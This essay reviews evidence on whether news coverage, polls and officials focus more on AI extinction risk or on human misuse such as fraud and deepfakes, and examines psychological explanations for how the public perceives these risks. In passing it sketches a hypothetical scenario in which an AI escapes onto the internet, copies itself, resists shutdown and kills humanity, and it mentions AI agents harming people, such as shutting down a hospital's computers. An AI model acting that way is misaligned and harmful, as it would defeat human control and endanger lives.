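The classification was much less reliable this time, with an accuracy score of 0.60. In a test sample of 1,060 effects, GPT-4o put 155 into a plainly wrong category. But it found at least 70 percent of the existential effects that people had identified, so counting those it missed would raise the 7 percent to about 10 percent at most. The figure for deception also contains errors, and the true gap could be narrower or wider than it looks. This count doesn't independently confirm the six-country count, because both used the same database, the same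 period and nearly the same search terms.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The articles cover equal periods before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share that used the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. That works out to an increase from about 50 articles using that language a month to about 377.

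To find out what the danger was, two people each read 400 sentences containing this kind of language, half from before the release and half from after it. One judged that AI was the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Ryazanov and his co-authors attribute the rise primarily to dangers from particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, and secondarily to very broad or unspecified threats. These broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28 percent of the later sentences by one reader's count and 30.5 percent by the other's. The remaining AI dangers, which were more specific, appeared in 36 or 37 percent of the later sentences.

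Some readers might take an unexplained warning that AI is "dangerous" to mean extinction, and others might take it to mean fraud. Critics who felt in early 2023 that the news had become more alarmist were right about the tone, but much of the new alarm concerned present misuse. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it includes almost none of the coverage that followed.

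The other samples mostly lack newspapers that charge for access, but *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI from three of them, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. About 10 percent discussed AI's contribution to crime, war or security problems, and 9 percent discussed fake news and deepfakes. Another 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or compared AI to a runaway train, but only a few said it might threaten humanity's existence.

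This study is only indirectly relevant to the present dispute, because its articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT and most of the public warnings. It does show that leading American newspapers were not already in the habit of writing about the end of the world, since nine in ten of the articles focused on the present.

If attention means the number of articles, the premise was false between January 2022 and October 2024. But none of these four counts covers 2025 or 2026, and a great deal happened in September 2026.

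### September 2026

The new warnings began on 8 September with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, followed by Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. By 12 September Amodei and the heads of three rival companies had backed a slowdown. In 2023 some of the best-known warnings came from people who were outside the leading companies or had just left them, but this time several of the companies' own leaders joined in.

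Pollsters responded within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. "Terrified" overstates this result, since a person can believe that something could happen without fearing it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that people in Britain had also become more worried after the week's warnings.

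Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026). Such harm could range from extinction to a lesser incident, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers while trying to complete a task.

Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) reported that 64 percent of respondents chose "too fast" in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The result doesn't show which danger they had in mind, since an office worker afraid of losing a job and a researcher afraid of extinction could both give that answer.

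Stories about extinction may well have outnumbered stories about misuse for part of September. In the 27-country sample, existential risk would have needed to appear about two and a half times as often as it did to match deception and manipulation, and a month of resignations and warnings could have caused that increase. The polls don't show whether this happened, because they measure what people think, not what newspapers printed. Some of the month's alarming stories also concerned things that AI agents had already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and it isn't clear that these belong with speculation about extinction.

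### Survival or misuse

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is the most useful of the autumn polls because it covered both kinds of danger. In the pollster's summary, 38 percent of American adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, or 73 percent in total, that AI systems of the future "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent not concerned at all.

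Quinnipiac then asked which concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 percent gave no opinion. So three weeks after Coxon resigned, with extinction prominent in the news, a majority was more worried about human users than about autonomous AI.

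This is good evidence that fear of uncontrollable machines has not made people forget about human attackers. It is weaker evidence that the public worries about ordinary criminals, the third position's focus. "Harm to humanity" suggests something bigger than bank theft, and some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist with a biological weapon, which would be both misuse and catastrophe.

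The September warnings also seem to have had little effect on what people expect from AI in their own lives. Fifty-three percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in its March survey.

### Changes since 2023

The 73 percent is far higher than the figures YouGov has reported, but that doesn't mean concern has jumped, because the questions were worded differently. YouGov asked people how concerned, if at all, they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This describes a definite and total outcome, while "could potentially threaten" requires only a possibility, so more people will say that the milder statement concerns them. A trend is easier to see when the same question is asked each time.

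The share of Americans concerned that AI could cause human extinction was about the same in June 2025 as in April 2023, after two years of public argument about the risk. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults in April 2023, soon after the pause letter, and found that 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, or 46 percent in total. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, the total was 43 percent. YouGov (2025) reported 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

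YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. A tendency for vivid stories to grip everyone would not explain an increase among liberals alone. In the 27-country sample, outlets with a right-wing bias had mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-biased ones, in 9.1 percent of articles against 6.8 percent.

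Americans were similarly divided over how serious AI risks are in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey conducted on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. People's views of AI may now depend partly on their views of the politicians and executives who talk about it.

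Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the broader question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It then barely moved, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The rise coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT and the first big wave of extinction warnings, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

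YouGov's question about extinction also has a flaw, which a commenter pointed out in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. When asked how concerned they are about a possibility, people may answer based on how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or based only on how bad it would be. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be very bad, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million could sincerely answer "very concerned".

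### How extinction ranks against other worries

Public concern about different dangers can be compared using answers from the same survey. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 16 percent of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, and 63 percent about the spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes. Half were very concerned that people would become more dependent on technology.

Another YouGov survey, from 2026, asked about technology in general and found that 41 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. About twice as many were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84 percent), personal privacy (83 percent) and government surveillance (76 percent). These aren't all cases of misuse, since misinformation can spread by mistake and companies can invade privacy legally, but people can picture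 someone causing each of them. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

Pollsters can influence answers by listing dangers, while open-ended interviews show what people raise themselves. YouGov held such interviews about AI in 2026 and grouped the answers by topic. One topic covered misuse and ways to prevent it, including violence, criminal activity and other security threats. It was the most emotionally charged topic, with low sentiment and high engagement scores. YouGov's analysts saw a fairly widespread belief that bad actors could use AI against the public. The topic also included self-harm, so some of the emotion concerned vulnerable users rather than attackers.

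An October poll found that 57 percent of Americans viewed AI negatively (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society*, 2026). The risks they cited included hacking and job loss.

### Concern without salience

None of this shows that people think much about AI misuse. Someone can be very concerned about a danger when asked and hardly think about it otherwise.

Most voters in a 2026 survey who thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct did not rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the survey, which The Argument, an American magazine, conducted among 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent of those surveyed thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction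 likely and did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

A voter who thinks extinction is likely may still sensibly rank food prices above it, because it seems far off or because no candidate seems able to prevent it, so "don't care" is too harsh a description. But the result counts against the claim that catastrophic scenarios dominate the public mind. If they did, more of the people who believe them would mention AI when asked what matters most.

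The 6 percent covers every reason for caring about AI, including jobs, so AI misuse can't have been a leading issue either. The figure might leave out some concern about misuse, since someone worried about cloned voices might have named crime instead, just as a search for AI articles misses some reports of fraud. The survey also took place three months before the September warnings, which may have raised the figure since. Even so, the premise has little support as a claim about public attention. Catastrophe ranks below misuse when surveys compare the two, and before September 2026 AI as a whole ranked low among voters' priorities.

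### Officials' time and money

News counts and polls don't measure how officials spend their time, and laws are only a rough guide. By a count of the AI bills Governor Newsom signed in 2024, misuse got far more attention than catastrophe, but the catastrophic-risk bill he vetoed may have taken more hours of negotiation than all the others together. A count of hearings and meetings would be a better measure. Price and Connelly observed that the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk in 2023, which shows that officials gave it some time, but the premise that they gave it more than they gave fraud, hacking or propaganda remains unproven.

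Spending on the two dangers is hard to compare because most spending on stopping criminals isn't labeled as AI-related. A bank's fraud department handles cloned voices and stolen cards from the same budget, and a police unit that investigates blackmail takes the case whether the photographs are real or AI-generated. Misuse almost certainly receives far more money than catastrophe if all of that spending counts, but the answer is much less clear if only spending prompted by AI counts. Catastrophe could then be ahead in some areas, such as grants for AI safety research.

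A donor's motive may not match what the money pays for. Much of the work that the Future of Life Institute funded at the Federation of American Scientists, for example, concerns states, criminals and terrorists. Sorting grants by the donor's greatest fear would put that money under catastrophe, while sorting them by subject would put much of it under misuse.

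## Why vivid scenarios hold attention

Up to October 2024, more news articles mentioned misuse than catastrophe, yet many critics had the impression that coverage of catastrophe was everywhere. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such impressions arise, and their findings also suggest why a story about the end of humanity is hard to ignore. But the original experiments did not involve AI, and several of the findings would also predict interest in deepfakes and hackers.

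### Examples that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) calls this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember. But some things are easy to remember for other reasons, and people then overestimate how common they are.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose first for most of them. It is much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter.

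In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Something similar may have happened with AI news. Warnings of extinction often come from famous people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, while the victim in a scam story is usually unknown to readers. Someone who read 19 articles about extinction and 20 about scams might remember the extinction articles better and conclude that there were more of them. This is only a guess, since the experiment used names rather than news, but it would explain why critics came to believe something the counts contradict.

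Tversky and Kahneman thought availability also affects how people judge events that have never happened. People imagine a story that leads to the event, and if a compelling one comes to mind, the event seems likely. They suggested that many readers would have felt that accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one, but this was an everyday observation that they didn't test.

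Availability can also make people complacent. Tversky and Kahneman cited research on flood plains, where managers seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods. By the same reasoning, people may find it hard to take seriously the idea of a machine escaping human control because they have never seen it happen. Someone who has received a scam call can easily imagine a more convincing one.

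### Details that make a story convincing

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail is one more thing that has to be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said that as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

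In case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, the researchers gave another group the option that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57 percent still rated the feminist version as more likely. The mistake was less common when people had a reason to think carefully. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist version. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, later found that mild incentives reduced the error.

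The experiments on forecasting are closer to the debate about AI. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in the following year. One group gave an average chance of 2.2 percent to a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other group gave an average of 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people, although an earthquake was only one of many possible causes of such a flood.

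Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

A scenario about AI might have five steps. A company builds a system far more capable than people, the system gets onto the internet, it copies itself to computers its makers don't control, attempts to shut it down fail, and it kills most of humanity. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that each step is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then

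0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent.

A story with five steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, sounds likely but has only a 33 percent chance of happening. Adding a sixth step, in which the system earns money to pay for the computers, might make the story more convincing because it answers an obvious question. If that step is also 80 percent likely, the chance of the whole story falls to 26 percent.

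But other scenarios add to the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose there are three, each with a 33 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 70 percent. They probably share some steps, though, which would lower that figure. If all three need the same first step, and that step has an 80 percent chance, the total falls to about 64 percent, and adding more scenarios that need this step could not raise it above 80 percent. The total is still nearly double the chance of any one scenario.

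Tversky and Kahneman also warned of this problem, writing that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Someone could therefore overestimate the chance of a particular story about AI and underestimate the chance of catastrophe in general. The two averages in the flood experiment are inconsistent, which could be because the second group rated the earthquake and flood too high, because the first group rated the flood too low, or both.

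A person who pictures one scam, such as a call from someone pretending to be their grandson, may feel confident they would spot it and forget how many other scams there are.

### Dread

People also care about more than how many deaths a hazard causes each year. Paul Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) describes a study in which four groups ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it twentieth.

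The groups largely agreed that the risks of nuclear power were involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and likely to be fatal. Slovic found that such ratings tend to cluster. He called one cluster "dread risk", which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Another, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted it regulated.

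Extinction caused by AI would score very high for dread and high as an unknown risk. Fraud with a cloned voice is also new and hard to detect, but the victim survives and the worst loss is usually money. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* compares plane crashes with heart disease, which kills many more people, but one at a time and in different places, and frightens us less. A wave of fraud, like heart disease, harms people separately and in different places.

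Dread can be reasonable. A society can recover more easily from 100,000 deaths spread over many years and places than from the loss of a whole city, so it makes sense to fear losing the city more, even if the death toll is the same. Experts who thought the public was too worried about nuclear power could point to a record of annual deaths. There is no such record for AI takeover, so it is harder to say how much dread would be too much.

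### When the odds stop mattering

When a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people tend to think about how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that this distorts both private decisions and public policy. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the same increase in probability raised the amount only from $7 to $10.

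Vivid descriptions can have a similar effect. Reason's *Fear Factor* describes an experiment by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading an emotional account of cancer.

People often ignore differences between small probabilities even when they feel no strong emotion. In another study that Sunstein cites, people would pay the same average amount for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Sunstein thinks people often sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and don't ask how unsafe. Below some threshold they treat a risk as zero, and above it they may pay far more than the expected loss. This could explain why some people dismiss extinction from AI entirely while others are preoccupied with it, even if their estimates of its probability are similar.

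If Sunstein is right, a frightened reader may react in much the same way whether an expert puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Sunstein also cites studies in which people became more worried about an unlikely danger after a discussion of it, even when most of what they heard was credible reassurance. An article arguing that AI won't kill everyone may therefore leave some readers more worried.

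It is harder to call this a mistake with AI than with the shock, because the researchers told people exactly how likely the shock was, but nobody knows how likely extinction is. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when they can't assign probabilities.

### Negative words in headlines

There is good evidence that negative wording attracts some extra readers. Upworthy, a website known for its viral headlines, used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines that visitors saw more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each additional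 positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

On average, 1,390 of every 100,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, and a negative word added about 32 more clicks. A publisher that writes thousands of headlines might care about that difference, but it is too small to explain why one subject would dominate the news.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words connected with fear would attract clicks, but these words slightly reduced clicks. Words connected with sadness increased them, and words connected with anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, since others can see what they share but not what they read.

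So these tests don't support the idea that publishers win readers by frightening them with AI. They also compared headlines for the same story, so they don't show which subjects readers prefer. An editor could use negative words in a headline about extinction or in one about a pensioner who lost her savings.

### How dangers become news

Journalists and editors choose what to report before readers choose what to read. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes how problems compete for attention in the places where people define and discuss them, such as newspapers, parliaments, courts and campaign groups. Limits on newspaper pages or parliamentary committee hours mean that these places can't fit in every problem, and seriousness alone doesn't decide which ones get attention. Drama and novelty help, and so does a link to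 themes that already matter in the culture. People lose interest when they hear the same claims too often, so a problem needs new drama to stay in view.

The extinction warnings of 2023 had several of these advantages. Many readers had never heard a company's chief executive say that the kind of product it made might end humanity. When the warnings returned in September 2026, they came with a resignation, a startling percentage and an agreement between rivals. There was also conflict, first between Jacob Coxon and his former employers and then between the companies and David Sacks, which gave reporters two sides to quote.

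Many people have seen a robot uprising in a film, so a journalist can refer to *The Terminator* instead of explaining what loss of control would look like. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought that stories about its everyday use are told less often because they are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising.

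But these scholars thought that other frightening stories did well too. They described "existentially spectacular" stories, in which a superintelligence takes over, and "individually threatening" ones, in which AI endangers someone's livelihood or safety. They thought the media neglected ordinary and nuanced stories, which would not rule out coverage of a dramatic crime. However, the interviews show only what experts believed about the media, not what the media published.

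A wave of fraud holds attention less easily because it consists of many small crimes. The first theft with a cloned voice was news, but later ones are so similar that a reporter needs a famous victim or a record loss to make them interesting. Confidence tricks are also familiar, so AI can look like a minor change to an old crime. Many victims never report what happened because they are embarrassed or doubt that the police can help. Fraud as a whole may make the news only once a year, when an agency publishes its statistics.

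Other kinds of misuse make better news. A deepfake of a president shows a famous person and gives editors a picture to print, and an attack that shuts down a hospital is dramatic and has identifiable victims. This may partly explain why misuse featured so heavily in the counts of news articles.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued that risks experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern because psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify the public's response to a hazard. The same processes can also dampen it. A single resignation can lead to interviews, polls about the interviews, and articles about the polls, while a scam that its victim keeps secret draws no public response.

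### Two warnings compared

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is a single 22-word sentence. Two months earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, published an alert called *Scammers use AI to enhance their family emergency schemes*. The alert opens with a phone call from a panicked grandson who says he has wrecked the car and landed in jail.

| | Extinction statement | Fraud alert |
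|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Hundreds of named scientists and executives | A government agency |
| Who does the harm | Not specified | A scammer |
| Who suffers it | Humanity | The reader |
| How it happens | Not specified | The scammer clones a voice from a short audio clip |
| What it resembles | Pandemics and nuclear war | Older scams aimed at grandparents |
| What to do | Make the risk a global priority | Call the person back on a number you know |

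The fraud alert, with its characters, plot and frightened voice, is more vivid than the extinction statement, which is a sentence without a story. Yet the statement became one of the best-known warnings about AI, which is hard to explain if extinction gets attention because the stories about it are vivid.

The word "extinction" evokes dread, and the sentence's comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war call up images readers already have. The signatures made it news. The sentence also avoids the conjunction problem, because it claims only that there is a risk, not that a particular sequence of steps will occur. This made it easier for people who disagree about how AI might kill everyone to sign the same statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, with its emailed DNA sequences, is far more vivid, but it gives a sceptic many more details to attack.

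The fraud alert reduces dread, as a good public warning should, by describing a familiar kind of crime and a simple defence. A danger that a phone call can prevent doesn't feel uncontrollable, so it is less likely to lead the news.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are more useful where they make different predictions, because it would be easy to find one that fits any fear. Fear of extinction could be attributed to dread, for example, and fear of deepfakes to availability.

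| Explanation | What we should see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Availability | Concern rises after a memorable case and fades as people forget it |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed scenario seems more likely than the same outcome without details |
| Dread | Extinction worries people more than fraud does, even without a recent example |
| Probability neglect | Concern hardly changes when experts raise or lower their estimates |
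| Negative wording | A negative headline attracts more clicks whatever the danger |

Polling is evidence against dread as the main explanation. In a June 2025 poll, almost four times as many Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes as about AI ending the human race. Availability explains this better, since most people have seen a deepfake but have no example of human extinction to recall. However, availability doesn't easily explain why concern about extinction didn't rise over the previous two years, when warnings should have made it easier to imagine.

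People may need real cases before they pay attention to a risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) compared worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when newspapers reported the deaths of particular people who had been talking to chatbots, most of all in August 2025, after the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after years near zero.

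This fits availability well, but searches are a rough measure of interest. Someone who fears superintelligence might never search for "AI extinction", and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement.

The polls and searches provide little evidence about the conjunction fallacy, but researchers could easily test for it. They could ask one group how likely AI is to kill a billion people by 2100, and another how likely terrorists are to use AI to design a virus that kills a billion people by then. If the second group gave the higher figure, the same error that critics blame for fear of superintelligence would have made misuse seem more likely. To test for probability neglect, researchers could tell some people that experts put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and others that they put it at 0.1 percent, then compare how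 worried the two groups are.

### Being noticed and moving people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction from AI have attracted a great deal of attention without changing what anyone does. They work in advocacy and strategy at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, including rules against catastrophic risk, but they advise talking about other things first.

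The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

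Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract says that existential risk came last across all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This evidence is useful, partly because it is unwelcome to people who care about extinction and presumably want to talk about it. But the method only compares messages with one another, so one theme would have come last even if every message had been highly persuasive. Respondents also said what would move them to act, but didn't have to do anything. And with three messages per theme, a single weak one can pull down the average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

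The test also didn't include fraud, hacking or deepfakes, so it can't show that misuse would mobilise people better than extinction. The closest theme was weapons of mass destruction, which did modestly well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons are more familiar than a rogue superintelligence, so the result doesn't establish that a catastrophe becomes more persuasive when people can imagine someone causing it.

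Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction holds attention poorly, though they admit they have no direct evidence for any of them in the case of AI. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. This is hard to reconcile with the huge public interest in suicides linked to chatbots, which also remind people of death.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth and so don't see how quickly AI could improve. Good evidence supports the general tendency. In a 1973 study of availability, Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median guess was 512, far below the correct answer of 40,320. But a person can fear extinction without having any view about how fast AI is improving, so this is at best a partial explanation.

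The third reason, that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, is the most convincing. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot far more easily than being killed by tiny machines. Films may make this worse, because people associate killer robots with entertainment, which can make a serious warning sound like fiction. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and is often credited with changing opinion, seems to be an exception. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

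Fraud is personally relevant because almost anyone can receive a scam call, but that may not be enough to make it a good subject for campaigners. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who reads that they can beat a cloned voice by hanging up and calling back may likewise decide that preventing fraud is up to them, and never ask why the bank allowed the transfer.

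Not every warning needs to move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters don't rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens. An extinction warning that doesn't move most voters could therefore still change the law by persuading a few ministers. A fraud warning works if it leads a grandmother to hang up on a scam call and phone her grandson.

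## Whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about present harm

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested 10,800 people and found little support for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that greater fear of extinction reduces concern about harms such as biased software or fraud. Their experiments concern individual opinions. The evidence is weaker for legislators, funders and editors, who have fixed hours, budgets and pages.

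### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with their opening text, about existential risk for one group, immediate harms for another and AI's benefits for the third. The fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

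Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 participants separately rated likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

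The researchers registered 69 hypotheses. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and by convention researchers take a value below 0.05 seriously. If none of the 69 effects existed, we should still expect three or four P values below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values below allow for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
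|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
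| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the existential headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also went up, though only the increase in Study 1 was clearly larger than chance would explain. In Study 3, people still rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Such a fall would be expected if people judge harms by contrast, so that a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. In the same study, existential headlines also made immediate harm seem more likely, although that result could easily be due to chance.

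Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was slightly positive, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. This is consistent with a fall of up to roughly 0.2 points, but not with one of 0.42. But the studies weren't identical. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated them all. There could still be a small contrast effect that appears only under some conditions.

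### What the experiments leave open

Participants read either five headlines or none and answered questions immediately afterwards. By 2024, all of them had lived through a year of public warnings about extinction, so the experiments measure only the effect of a few more. If the 2023 warnings had already drawn concern away from present harms, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

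The immediate harms were also mostly structural. The dominant concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Misinformation can be misuse, and Hoes and Gilardi mention deepfake pornography when they describe the debate, but voice-cloning gangs and hackers were not the focus. It seems unlikely that headlines about extinction would reduce worry about fraud without reducing worry about bias, but the experiments don't rule it out.

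Ratings have a more basic limitation, which is that they don't force people to choose between risks. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister with one free afternoon has to choose which to work on. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if existential risk means the end of humanity. Perhaps people use the top of the scale for anything serious. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to support a petition for responsible AI development. These tasks are closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

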